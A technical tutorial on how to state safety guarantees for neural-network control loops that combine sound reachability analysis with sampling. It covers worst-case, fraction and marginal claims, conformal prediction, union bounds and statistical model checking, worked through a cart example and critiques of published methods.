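# How to State Safety Guarantees That Combine Sampling with Sound Closed-Loop Verification

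## What a safety claim says, and where samples can enter it

Closed-loop verification aims to prove that a machine under automatic control will stay out of the states its designers have ruled out. In a closed loop, the controller reads the physical system's state and issues a command, the system moves, and the controller reads the new state. The controller in many recent drones, cars and legged robots is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of parameters that engineers fit to data instead of writing rules by hand.

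Proofs about such loops take a lot of computation, and the amount grows with the size of the network and the number of state variables. Researchers have therefore begun to combine sound analysis with sampling. Sound analysis covers every state in a set at once. Sampling means running the system, or a simulator, from a limited number of starting points and drawing a conclusion from the results. A verification method that uses both is called a hybrid pipeline. Papers on hybrid pipelines often end with a sentence such as "the system is safe with confidence 99.9%", which can stand for several claims of very different strength, depending on how the samples were used.

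### The loop, the tube and the verdict "unknown"

A cart rolls towards a wall and must stop before reaching it. It starts between 8 and 10 metres away. Once a second, a small neural network reads the distance and sets the speed for the next second. Suppose the trained network always outputs a speed in metres per second equal to half the distance in metres, so that from 8 metres the cart covers 4 metres in the next second. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, writes the general closed loop as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)), where f describes the physics and π is the controller. For the cart, the state is the distance d, and d_{t+1} = d_t − π(d_t) = d_t/2.

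The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, from any permitted start. For the cart, it spans 4 to 5 metres after one second, 2 to 2.5 after two, and 1 to 1.25 after three. Together, these sets up to a chosen horizon, here three seconds, form the reachable tube. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that one can prove a system avoids an unsafe set by showing that the forward reachable set does not intersect it. The wall is at d = 0, and the tube stays at least a metre away from it.

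The cart's tube is easy to compute exactly because each step halves the distance to the wall. With a real network and nonlinear physics, exact tubes usually can't be computed, so tools compute a sound overapproximation, a set that provably contains every reachable state and may also contain states that no run reaches. These extra states can appear when a tool bounds the network and the physics separately. For starts from 8 to 10 metres, the speed lies between 4 and 5. Because the tool doesn't track which speed belongs to which distance, it must allow for the nearest start at the highest speed, 8 − 5 = 3, and the farthest start at the lowest speed, 10 − 4 = 6. It therefore reports 3 to 6 metres, while the true range is 4 to 5. The next step gives 0 to 4.5, and the one after that gives −2.25 to 4.5. The negative distances mean that the computed tube passes through the wall, although no run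 of the cart does.

The right verdict here is "unknown", because an overapproximation can touch the wall only through its extra states, even when every real run misses it. Had it missed the wall, that would have proved safety, since it contains every real run. One remedy is to cut the starting range into four half-metre pieces and repeat the same crude arithmetic on each. The nearest piece, 8 to 8.5 metres, leads to 3.75–4.5, then 1.5–2.63, then 0.19–1.88. The other three pieces start farther away and stay farther away, so every start is now proved safe. Verifiers automate this process under the name branch and bound. A tool can also carry the link between speed and distance through the whole calculation, which for the cart recovers the exact tube.

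*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses both remedies in a verifier called CLIPPER. Its comparison of six tools on twelve benchmark problems shows that an inconclusive result does not mean the specification is false. On the adaptive cruise control problem, CROWN-Reach reached no verdict, while the other five tools proved the same specification in times between half a second and just under two minutes. Every tool that accepted the quadrotor problem or the spacecraft docking problem as input failed to solve it. The successful proofs cover discrete-time versions of the systems, not their original continuous motion.

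Li and colleagues' verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A "falsified" result requires a concrete counterexample, which sampling can provide without any statistical argument. Akinwande and colleagues ran the same random sampler over the starting states of their benchmarks, and any sampled run that entered the unsafe set refuted the claim that all runs avoid it.

A sound tool can return "unknown", which wastes time, but it must never wrongly return "safe", because that invalidates the guarantee. Even when the mathematics is sound, the software can give wrong answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports on a yearly contest for tools that mostly check networks in isolation. Its table of incorrect results, which also counts missing counterexamples, has 437 entries for one tool, SobolBox. The organisers' longer-term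 goal is to require solvers to produce a proof whenever they conclude that no violation exists.

### Four statements and what is random in them

Let I be the set of permitted starts, and let safe(x) mean that the run from start x never touches the wall. Let S be the set of samples, and let P be a probability distribution over starts, such as "uniform between 8 and 10 metres". Pr_S is a probability over the draw of S, and Pr_x is a probability over a new start x drawn from P.

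| Claim | Written out | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case claim | ∀x ∈ I: safe(x) | Nothing |
| Worst-case claim with confidence | Pr_S( ∀x ∈ I: safe(x) ) ≥ 1−δ | The samples |
| Fraction claim with confidence | Pr_S( Pr_x( safe(x) ) ≥ 1−ε ) ≥ 1−δ | The samples, and separately the new start |
| Marginal claim | Pr_{S,x}( safe(x) ) ≥ 1−α | The samples and the new start, averaged together |

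The branch-and-bound argument for the cart delivers the worst-case claim. One bad start anywhere between 8 and 10 metres would make it false.

A worst-case claim with a confidence level still covers every start. Whether every start is safe is a fixed fact about the cart, so the probability in the table's formula applies to the method's report, which depends on the random samples. On an unlucky draw, the method may produce the report "every start is safe" for a cart that has a bad start, and δ limits how often that happens. If engineers repeated the whole procedure many times on an unsafe cart, at most a share δ of the repetitions would end in a false certificate.

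The fraction claim gives up more. Suppose a patch of oil sends the cart into the wall from a band of starts one millimetre wide, which is one two-thousandth of the range. A thousand uniformly random trial runs all miss the band with probability 61%. If more than 1% of starts were bad, 459 such runs would all come out clean with probability below 0.99^459, which is just under 0.01. So 459 clean runs justify the claim "with confidence 99%, at least 99% of starts are safe". That claim is true of the oily cart, although the worst-case claim is false. More clean runs shrink ε, the allowed fraction of unsafe starts, but never to zero.

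The fraction also depends on P. If an operator always releases the cart from the same chalk mark in the oily band, the cart crashes every time and the theorem is still correct. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, distinguishes worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals. It notes that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and rest on assumptions about the inputs that may fail in use. It also notes that worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain at scale and need assumptions about the environment.

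So far the only randomness has come from the choice of starts. A real floor adds its own, since the wheels may slip differently in two runs from the same spot. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey, keep the two apart: probability in the system's evolution describes how its trajectories vary, while probability over the sampled data describes how far to trust a conclusion drawn from finitely many samples. Both can occur in one theorem. With w for the slip in a single run, it might read

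Pr_S( ∀x ∈ I: Pr_w( the run from x is safe ) ≥ 0.999 ) ≥ 0.99.

The 0.999 describes chance in the floor's behavior, and the 0.99 describes chance in the experiment. A theorem about a deterministic cart can also contain percentages, but they describe the engineers' data or their choice of starting states, not chance in the cart's motion.

Readers cannot tell the claims apart by their notation, because the letters vary between papers. Samari and colleagues write ε₁ for the tolerated violation and ε₂ for the confidence parameter. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write 1−δ for marginal coverage, which is 1−α in this report, and β for the failure probability over the draw of the data.

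### A bound from ten runs

Marginal claims usually come from conformal prediction, a technique that uses ranked errors on calibration samples to bound the error on one new sample. Suppose the real cart departs slightly from the halving rule because its wheels slip. Engineers make ten runs from random starts. For each run, they record the largest gap between the model's predicted distance and the measured distance over the three seconds. The sorted gaps, in centimetres, are 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14, 17, 21, 26 and 34.

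If an eleventh run and the first ten are independent draws from one distribution, the new gap is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking. (The runs need only be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable.) Only one of those places is above 34 centimetres, so the new gap is at most 34 centimetres with probability at least 10/11, or about 91%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

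For K calibration scores and a target of 1−α, Lindemann and colleagues compute p = ⌈(K+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and use the p-th smallest score as the bound. With K = 10 and a target of 90%, p is 9.9 rounded up to 10, so the bound is the largest gap. With a target of 95%, p is 11, and the bound is infinite because there is no eleventh score. A finite bound needs K ≥ (1−α)/α, which for 95% means 19 runs. The "+1" matters a good deal with so few runs. Taking the plain 90th percentile of the ten gaps would select the ninth, 26 centimetres, for which the ranking argument gives only 9/11, or 82%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that when K times the target is a whole number, this method's average coverage falls short by the target divided by K+1, here about eight percentage points.

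The 91% is an average over both the ten calibration runs and the eleventh. The engineers, however, drew their ten runs only once, so their bound is fixed at 34 centimetres, and the share of future runs that stay below it is a fixed number they do not know. A marginal guarantee does not ensure that this share will be close to the target with high probability (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). The distribution of the share over possible calibration draws is known exactly, however. If the n scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution and the bound is the k-th smallest, the share follows the Beta(k, n+1−k) law (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, 2026).

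When the bound is the largest gap from ten runs, its coverage falls below t with probability t^10, because that happens only when all ten gaps land in the lowest share t of the distribution. Even if a team follows the procedure correctly, coverage is below 90% with probability 0.9^10, about 35%, and below 80% with probability about 11%. More data narrows this spread slowly. Ramos and colleagues use thirty calibration scores and a 90% target, which selects the 28th smallest score, and find coverage below 85% with probability about 0.15 and below 80% with probability about 0.04.

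A calibration-conditional guarantee applies to the one bound actually computed. It is the fraction claim from the table, with "the gap stays below the bound" in place of "safe". With confidence 1−δ over the calibration draw, the bound covers at least 1−ε of new cases. Solving t^10 = 0.05 for the fraction covered gives t = 0.74, so from the same ten runs the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the gap stays below 34 centimetres in at least 74% of new runs. To cover 90% of runs at that confidence, with the largest gap as the bound, they need 29 runs. Lindemann and colleagues also give a cruder correction that raises the quantile level by √(ln(1/δ)/(2K)). For ten runs and 95% confidence the increase is 0.39, and the largest gap is then guaranteed to cover only about 52% of runs, so the exact law is well worth using for small samples.

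A marginal guarantee is also easy to misread when the verdict depends on the data. Suppose a fault sends the cart into the wall in one run out of five, and the engineers report "safe" only if none of their ten runs crashes. They report "safe" with probability 0.8^10, about 11%. When they do, the next run is safe with probability 80%, well short of 91%. The theorem still holds because it limits the probability that the engineers report "safe" and the next run crashes, which is only about 2%.

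### Three roles for samples

In a hybrid pipeline, samples can help find a candidate that a sound tool then verifies. A standard way to show that a loop settles at its target is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. Li and colleagues describe how to train a neural network to be such a function and then use a verifier to check the decrease for every state in a region, up to a small tolerance near the target. Training can use any number of sampled states, but the final claim is worst-case, with no δ, because the proof also covers states not used in training. CLIPPER also separates tuning from proof, but without samples. It tunes the slopes of the planes that bound the physics, and Akinwande and colleagues prove that the bounds hold for any slopes, so better tuning gives tighter bounds and fewer "unknown" results.

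Samples can also supply a premise that the sound part of the argument needs. For the cart, the sound part gives a final distance of 1 to 1.25 metres under the halving rule. If the real cart never strays more than 34 centimetres from the model, enlarging that interval by 34 centimetres on each side, a step called inflation, gives 0.66 to 1.59 metres, and the cart misses the wall. This implication is a theorem, but its premise is supported by ten sampled runs, so the whole argument shows that the next run is safe with probability at least 10/11.

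In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues give a richer example, in which a robot must pass within 0.6 metres of two locations that it senses with noise. They calibrate a 95% bound C on the larger of the two sensor errors, then plan a path that passes within 0.6 − C metres of the sensed locations. By the triangle inequality, the path passes within 0.6 metres of the true locations whenever the sensor error is at most C. Over 500 repetitions, calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 gave coverage of 0.963, 0.947 and 0.957 for the sensor bound, and these differences from 0.95 are about what chance would produce. They note that the guarantee is marginal, so the 95% averages over calibration data as well as over the robot's task.

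Finally, samples can be the only evidence, as in the 459 clean runs. The scenario approach, which fits a safety certificate to sampled states, also gives fraction claims. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study methods that estimate a reachable set from the endpoints of sampled runs. These methods usually guarantee, with confidence 1−δ, that the estimate misses at most ε of the probability, but they point out that the missed part can be thin, rare and far from everything in the estimate. The guarantee can instead be one of geometric accuracy, meaning that every reachable state lies within r of the estimate and every point of the estimate lies within r of the reachable set. This is possible under regularity conditions, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables and with the time horizon. Their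 lower bound applies to every estimator built on independent endpoint samples. For an accuracy of a tenth of the initial set's radius, 95% confidence, and dynamics that can stretch distances by a factor of e (about 2.7) over the horizon, the bound is 213 samples in two dimensions and about 7.3 million in six. With fewer samples, every such estimator misses this accuracy more than one time in twenty on some system in the class.

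To tell these roles apart, one can replace the samples with arbitrary ones, leave the rest of the method unchanged, and ask whether a "safe" verdict would still be correct. If the Lyapunov function is trained on arbitrary samples, the verifier will most likely return "falsified" or "unknown", but if it returns "verified", the loop is stable, so the samples only proposed a candidate. If the cart's ten gaps are replaced with zeros, the method does not inflate the tube and reports "safe" for a cart that may skid into the wall, so the claim depends on those samples. To see whether such samples supplied a premise or were the only evidence, one can assume that the number they produced is correct and check what can still be proved. Assuming that the gap never exceeds 34 centimetres leaves a proof that covers every start, so the gap samples supplied a premise. Accepting the 459 clean runs proves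 nothing about untested starts, so those runs were the only evidence.

Methods that sample on a grid need a finer version of the check, one that separates false measurements from badly chosen points. Samari and colleagues describe certificates computed from states spaced closely enough to cover the whole region, together with a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how fast the quantity of interest can change between neighbouring states. Fabricated measurements would invalidate such a certificate. True measurements at badly chosen points would not, because the calculation uses the actual spacing and yields no certificate if the points are too sparse. The samples here supply measured facts, and for a deterministic system the result is a worst-case claim without a confidence level. If the points are independent random draws and the calculation takes their spacing from probability theory, the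 claim still covers every state but acquires a confidence parameter δ. Conformal bounds can fail even when every measurement is true, because an opponent who picks ten real runs, all from the stretch of floor where the wheels grip best, obtains a small bound that the next random run may well exceed.

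## How confidence levels pass through a sound proof

The sound proof for the cart showed that if the real cart never strays more than 34 centimetres from the model, it stops short of the wall. Let A be the event that this premise is true, and B the event that the cart is safe. Because A implies B, every outcome in A is also in B, so B is at least as probable as A. If the premise holds with confidence 1−δ, safety therefore holds with confidence at least 1−δ. The length of the proof doesn't affect this bound, because a sound proof has no error rate of its own.

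The probability of safety can be higher than the probability that the premise holds. The model cart always stays at least a metre from the wall, so a run that strays 50 centimetres from the model breaks the premise but still ends safely.

The safety claim has the same form as the premise. If an engineer derives the 34-centimetre limit from mechanics for every start, the safety claim is worst-case. If the limit comes from random samples plus a Lipschitz constant, and holds for all starts at once with 99% confidence, then every start is safe with 99% confidence. The ten calibration runs support only the two weaker claims already worked out for the gap, now applied to safety. One is that, with 95% confidence, at least 74% of new runs are safe. The other is that the next run is safe with 91% probability, averaged over calibration draws.

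When the premise covers only a fraction of cases, it is easy to overstate the conclusion. The tube calculation ranges over every start from 8 to 10 metres, but it covers a run only if the run respects the 34-centimetre limit. Given the samples, up to 26% of runs could break that limit, and the proof establishes nothing about those runs. It would therefore be wrong to summarise the result as "with confidence 95%, every start is safe".

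The engineers also run the proof with whatever limit their samples produced, and the proof might have failed with a larger one. So, as in the earlier example of the crashing cart, δ bounds only how often the tool reports "safe" while the premise is false.

### Several premises in one proof

Most proofs need more than one premise, such as an error bound at each time step. The union bound adds the failure probabilities. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of breaking its bound, the chance that any of them does is at most 50%, which leaves 50% confidence in the whole tube. This figure is exact if no run breaks more than one bound. If the failures are independent, the true value is 0.99^50, about 61%, and if they all occur in the same runs, it is 99%. An engineer who doesn't know how the failures are related can claim only 50%.

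If the allowed 1% error is divided equally among 50 steps, each step needs 99.98% confidence for the whole run to reach 99%. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, describe this division as standard practice and as conservative, and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the same rule for closed-loop verification. A finite conformal bound at 99.98% needs at least 4,999 calibration runs, compared with 99 for a single step at 99%.

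The cart's engineers avoided the problem by recording one number per run, the largest gap over all three seconds. This yields a single premise for the whole run, but it allows as much error in the first second, when errors are small, as in the last. Cleaveland and colleagues multiply each step's error by a weight before taking the largest. They choose the weights on separate data to make the resulting regions small. Each step's allowance is the common bound divided by that step's weight.

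The gain depends on the system. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on learned controllers in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, with 1,000 calibration runs and a 10% error budget per run. In most of their tasks the bounds nearly coincided, and on a two-dimensional quadrotor the plain union bound gave the better result. They attributed this to errors that stayed at a similar size over time.

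Suppose a verifier cuts the cart's starting range into four pieces and engineers calibrate a separate bound for each. The claim that all four bounds are good needs the union bound, so four confidence parameters of 1% add up to 4%. A claim about the next run needs no sum, because that run starts in only one piece. Its chance of failure is an average over the four pieces, so if each piece has a marginal failure rate of 5%, the overall rate is also 5%. Failure rates can't be averaged over time steps in this way, because every run passes through all of them.

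Multiplying probabilities gives a higher figure than the union bound, but it requires the events to be independent, or the second probability to hold given the first event. Suppose an oil patch lies on one of ten stretches of floor, a different one each day and each equally often. Any given stretch is clean on 90% of days. The product 0.9^10 suggests that the whole floor is clean on 35% of days, but it is never clean. The union bound correctly gives 0%. For two premises at 95%, multiplying gains little, since the product is 90.25% and the union bound is 90%.

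*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) does this carefully in a proof with two conformal bounds, the second of which depends on the value of the first. The proof shows that the second bound has its stated coverage for almost every value of the first, averages over those values, and adds the two failure rates. It fixes an outcome in which both bounds hold only after that, and then continues with ordinary calculus. The two failures may well be related, since both bounds concern the same new trajectory, but the sum is valid even if they are.

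Ma and colleagues multiply. They calibrate an error allowance around a learned model's predictions, draw N fresh starting states, and compute a tube for each. V is the set of starts whose tube misses the unsafe region. Their theorem bounds the probability Σ that a run is safe by

Σ ≥ ( |V|/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) ) · (1−α) · (1−δ).

The first bracket is the share of starting states that the tool declares safe, minus an allowance for sampling error. Multiplying it by 1−α is valid only if the tube contains the real run with probability 1−α from every starting state, which the theorem assumes. Conformal prediction does not provide this guarantee, because its coverage is an average over starting states. With finite calibration data, no method can guarantee coverage at each input for arbitrary distributions, as Colombo (2026) recalls in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*.

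Without that assumption, the failure rate must be subtracted from the declared share, because all the runs that leave their tubes might belong to starts that the tool declared safe. If the bound fails for 10% of runs, the safe share is at least the declared share minus 10 points. With the paper's settings of N = 2,000, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the sampling allowance is 3 points. If the tool declares 90% of starts safe, the theorem gives 74.4% and subtraction gives 77.0%, so the theorem is conservative. If the tool declares 40% safe, the theorem gives 31.6%, but subtraction supports only 27.0%. The two results are equal when the declared share, after the sampling allowance, is about 69%.

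The factor 1−δ is also in the wrong place. Σ is a fixed number for a given controller, and δ bounds the probability of drawing 2,000 starts for which the inequality is false. So δ belongs before the inequality, as "with confidence 95%". The α is an average over calibration draws, so the claim for the one allowance actually computed needs an ε in its place, with its own confidence parameter δ′. The repaired claim is that, with confidence 1−δ−δ′, the probability of a safe run is at least the corrected declared share minus ε.

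### Between one calibration and the next run

A calibration-conditional guarantee implies marginal coverage with an average failure rate α of at most ε+δ. At most a fraction δ of calibration draws are bad, and after a bad draw the next run may fail with any probability up to 1. After any other draw, it fails with probability at most ε. With 29 calibration runs and the largest gap as the bound, ε is 10% and δ is 5%, so the conversion gives a failure rate of at most 15%. Applying the ranking argument directly to the same 29 runs gives 1/30, about 3.3%, so a team that needs a marginal number should calculate it from the data and not from ε and δ.

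The reverse direction uses Markov's inequality, which says that a nonnegative quantity exceeds t with probability at most its average divided by t. Here the quantity is the share of future runs that break the computed bound, and its average over calibration draws is at most α. If α is 5%, the share can exceed 10% on at most half of all draws, because otherwise those draws alone would push the average above 5%. So a marginal guarantee of 95% gives only 50% confidence that violations stay under 10%. Getting 95% confidence the same way requires lowering α to 0.5%, which takes at least 199 calibration runs, compared with 29 for the exact calculation.

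Markov's inequality gives a loose bound because it uses no information about the method. For split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data, *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) cites a 2012 result by Vovk. Vovk's result is the cruder correction that Lindemann and colleagues give, solved for the confidence. In Colombo's form, coverage is at least 1−α−γ with confidence 1−e^(−2nγ²), where n is the number of calibration samples. With 1,000 samples and α and γ both 5%, the confidence that the violation rate is at most 10% is above 99%. The 2022 paper also notes that no similar finite-sample results were known for other distribution-free methods. For a method without such a result, Markov's inequality may be all a reader can apply to a published marginal guarantee.

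Colombo applies the same inequality across inputs. If coverage is 95% on average, then at least 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 50%. The guaranteed coverage falls to zero if it must hold for 95% of inputs. A tighter inequality uses the variance of coverage between inputs, which Colombo estimates at 0.007 to 0.015 on four standard datasets. At a variance of 0.01, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 65% or more. A controller with a 95% guarantee can therefore have starting states from which half the runs break the bound.

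### Selection, changed conditions and adversaries

When a tool returns "safe" for some starts and "unknown" for others, users are likely to act on the "safe" ones, and the errors may be concentrated there. If the premise fails for a share α of all cases and the tool declares a share s safe, the failure rate among the declared cases can reach α/s. With α at 5% and 20% of starts declared safe, up to a quarter of the runs that users trust may break the premise. To get a confidence level for the declared cases, engineers can freeze the list of declared starts, calibrate again with fresh runs drawn only from that list, and check that the proof still holds with the new bound.

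Training several controllers and deploying one that passes also raises the chance of a false certificate. If a team trains 20 bad controllers and tests each independently at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Dividing δ by the number of attempts keeps that chance to at most 5%, provided the team counts every attempt, including those it abandoned.

Changing the distribution weakens the guarantee in a similar way. Suppose engineers calibrate with starts spread evenly between 8 and 10 metres, but operators later release the cart only between 8 and 8.5 metres, also evenly. Starts in that half-metre are then four times as dense as in calibration, so if at most 1% of the old starts were bad, at most 4% of the new ones are. In general, ε is multiplied by the largest ratio of the new density to the old. Selection is the special case where this ratio is 1/s.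 The confidence 1−δ does not change, because it concerns samples the engineers drew before the distribution changed.

The ratio is often impossible to compute. A retrained controller steers the system through different states, so calibration runs under the old controller may not represent runs under the new one. If the new conditions include states that the old ones excluded, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

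It is also infinite when an adversary picks the state, because the adversary can choose the oily band every time. A claim about 99% of starts then offers no protection. A worst-case claim with confidence still holds, because it covers every start if the draw of samples is good. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) object on this ground, in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, to methods that place a distribution on a network's inputs. They argue that safety-critical uses typically need a worst-case analysis and that adversarial inputs often occupy a negligible part of the input space.

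Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, take the opposite view for non-adversarial settings. They consider worst-case robustness too strong for practical networks to satisfy and would accept a violation on a highly unlikely input. Which position suits a given deployment depends on who chooses the inputs, and that can't be determined from either paper's mathematics.

### Sound verdicts counted statistically

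So far, the proof has started from the result of sampling. Cardelli and colleagues instead run a proof on each sample and compute a statistic from the results. They study Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution, so drawing one set of weights gives an ordinary network. A verifier then proves either that no input in a given set changes that network's output by more than a threshold, or that some input does. They repeat this for many draws, and the share of networks that pass estimates the probability that a random network is robust.

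Estimating the probability to within 0.075, with at most a 7.5% chance of a larger error, requires at most 292 sampled networks under the Chernoff bound, which limits how far an observed share can stray from the true probability. When the probability is close to 0 or 1, a refined bound due to Massart requires fewer, for instance at most 181 once a confidence interval puts the probability above 0.9. This reduction matters because each sample requires a full verification.

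The order of quantifiers in such a claim matters. In the cart example, suppose that each day one random spot on the floor, a thousandth of the starting range wide, is too slippery. The cart is then safe from any fixed start on about 99.9% of days, but there is no day on which it is safe from every start. Cardelli and colleagues estimate the probability that all inputs are safe together. This is the stricter measure, and the one that matters if an adversary sees the day's floor before choosing the start.

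The statistical guarantee applies only to the distribution that the samples came from. Cardelli and colleagues approximated the weight distribution of a small digit classifier with three methods, which gave similar accuracy but very different robustness profiles. In further experiments, including those on traffic signs, they replaced the verifier with known attack algorithms. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful input exists, so those robustness figures may be too high.

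A verifier can also return "unknown", which has to count as a failure. Suppose 300 sampled systems give 240 "verified", 10 "falsified" and 50 "unknown". Counting the unknowns as failures gives a pass rate of 80%, and a valid one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the true probability of safety is about 76%. Dropping the unknowns gives 240 out of 250, or 96%, but that rate covers only the systems the verifier could decide, which are probably the easy ones. If all 50 undecided systems are unsafe, only 80% of the sample is safe.

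Sound analysis can also narrow down where to sample. Mangal and colleagues estimate the probability that two nearby inputs, drawn from a known distribution, give outputs that are too far apart. They run abstract interpretation, which computes sound overapproximations of a program's behaviour, backwards from the violation to find a set of regions that contains every violating pair. They then use importance sampling to draw pairs from these regions and weight them by how often they occur under the real distribution.

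Suppose a sound tool proves the cart safe from every start beyond 8.2 metres, and 10% of starts lie closer than that. The engineers make 459 runs from random starts in the unproved band, and none ends in a crash. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of starts in the band lead to a crash, so at most 0.1% of all starts do. Without the proof, establishing the 0.1% bound with the same confidence would take about 4,600 crash-free runs.

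Mangal and colleagues leave out the last step, however. Their algorithm adds up the estimated violation probabilities and returns "true" if the sum does not exceed ε. It computes no confidence interval, so a "true" result has no associated δ. The union bound can fix this by dividing δ among the regions, computing an upper confidence limit for each region with its share of δ, and comparing the sum of the limits with ε. The paper reports no experiments.

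### When the stated confidence is wrong

All these rules pass on the confidence level they start from. If an interval that claims 95% confidence contains the true value only 72% of the time, the sound proof passes on 72%. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happens in statistical model checkers, which estimate the probability or average of some outcome by running a random model many times. They call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is.

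By that standard, a sound method was the default in five of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, and in two of the ten that keep sampling until they reach a target precision.

The usual cause is the textbook (Wald) interval, which is the observed success rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard deviation. It is least reliable for success rates near 100%, where safety engineers use it most. After 100 runs without a crash, the estimated deviation is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point "100% safe". If the true crash rate is 1%, 100 runs will all be crash-free about 37% of the time, and each time the "95%" interval will miss the true rate. Refinements such as the Wilson score interval do better, but they guarantee the stated level only on average over all possible success rates.

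The Clopper–Pearson interval is valid for every success rate. It excludes the true rates that would make the observed count too improbable, by the same reasoning that gave 459 clean runs for 99%. After 100 clean runs, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 96.4% to 100%. The Okamoto bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, is also valid but gives a much wider interval, with a lower end of 86.4%. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with the Okamoto bound and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson.

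A common scheme recomputes the confidence interval after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. The width depends on the same data as the estimate, so the scheme tends to stop when the data happen to look good. Budde and colleagues show that it loses the guarantee even with Clopper–Pearson intervals. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this. To choose that number, they use a result from *What Are the Odds?* (2024), an earlier survey by Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, that the Clopper–Pearson interval is widest when half the runs succeed, so a tool can plan for that case. Cardelli and colleagues also update their interval after every sampled network, using a scheme from earlier work by Jegourel. Running the full 292 samples would remove any doubt about whether early stopping affects their guarantee.

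Budde and colleagues then measured error rates for averages, such as the expected cost of a run, on 44 benchmark problems. For each problem they repeated the estimation 5,000 times at a nominal 95% confidence level and counted how often the interval contained the reference value. The methods with a fixed sample size used 1,000 runs per estimate.

| Method | Problems below 95% | Significantly below | Worst coverage | Average coverage |
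|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | 31 | 10 | 90.8% | 94.6% |
| Student's t interval | 32 | 9 | 90.2% | 94.7% |
| Chow–Robbins (stops when the interval is narrow) | 24 | 16 | 72.3% | 93.7% |
| Hoeffding's inequality, fixed sample size | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality | 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |

The error rate on a single problem can be much higher than the average. On the worst benchmark, the early-stopping method was wrong 28% of the time instead of 5%. On a small model built to have a rare, very large outcome, the normal interval from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) avoid this by requiring known upper and lower limits on the outcome. Without any limit, no method can guarantee an interval for the average, because an outcome too rare to show up in the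 samples may still account for most of the average.

DKW also helps combine premises because it gives a confidence band for the whole distribution curve at once. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the true share of runs below any threshold lies within 4.3 percentage points of the observed share, for all thresholds together. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound several quantities from one set of runs without splitting δ between them. An engineer can also choose the error threshold after looking at the data, since the band covers every threshold.

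The claim has to account for the width of the confidence band. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that checks a network's outputs by sampling alone. One example looks for a ball that contains 99.9% of outputs, with 99.9% confidence and a band of 0.1 percentage points on either side, which takes 3,800,452 samples. The toolbox picks a radius of about 767, which contains 99.9% of the sampled outputs, and the paper describes the result as ensuring 99.9%. But the band allows the true share to be 0.1 points lower, so the result supports a claim of only 99.8%. To claim 99.9% using the band, the ball would have to contain every sample. With a Clopper–Pearson bound on the same data, it would only need to contain roughly 99.905% of them.

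## Samples that only propose what is then proved

When samples are used only to propose a candidate, as in training a Lyapunov function, and the candidate is then proved valid, the final claim is worst-case. Samples can be used the same way when computing a reachable tube.

### A fitted polynomial with a proved error

The crude arithmetic for the cart did not keep track of the link between speed and distance, so the computed range grew until it extended past the wall. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, met the same problem on a benchmark called Tora, an electromechanical system with a motor-driven rotating mass and a controller of 300 neurons. They first combined Sherlock, an existing tool that bounds a network's output over a set of inputs, with Flow*, an existing tool that computes tubes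 for differential equations. The tube grew uncontrollably after two control steps. Their new method replaces the output range with a formula for the output, and it completed all 20 steps.

The controller reads the state at regular intervals and holds its command constant in between. For each interval, the method goes through four steps:

1. It samples points from a region that contains every state the system can be in at that moment, and evaluates the network at each point.
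2. It fits a polynomial p to these values by least squares, with a penalty on large coefficients, which would slow down the next step.
3. It computes an error interval J such that the network's output lies in p(x) + J for every state x in the region.
4. It passes p(x) + J to Flow* as the command and computes the tube up to the next reading, where the procedure starts again.

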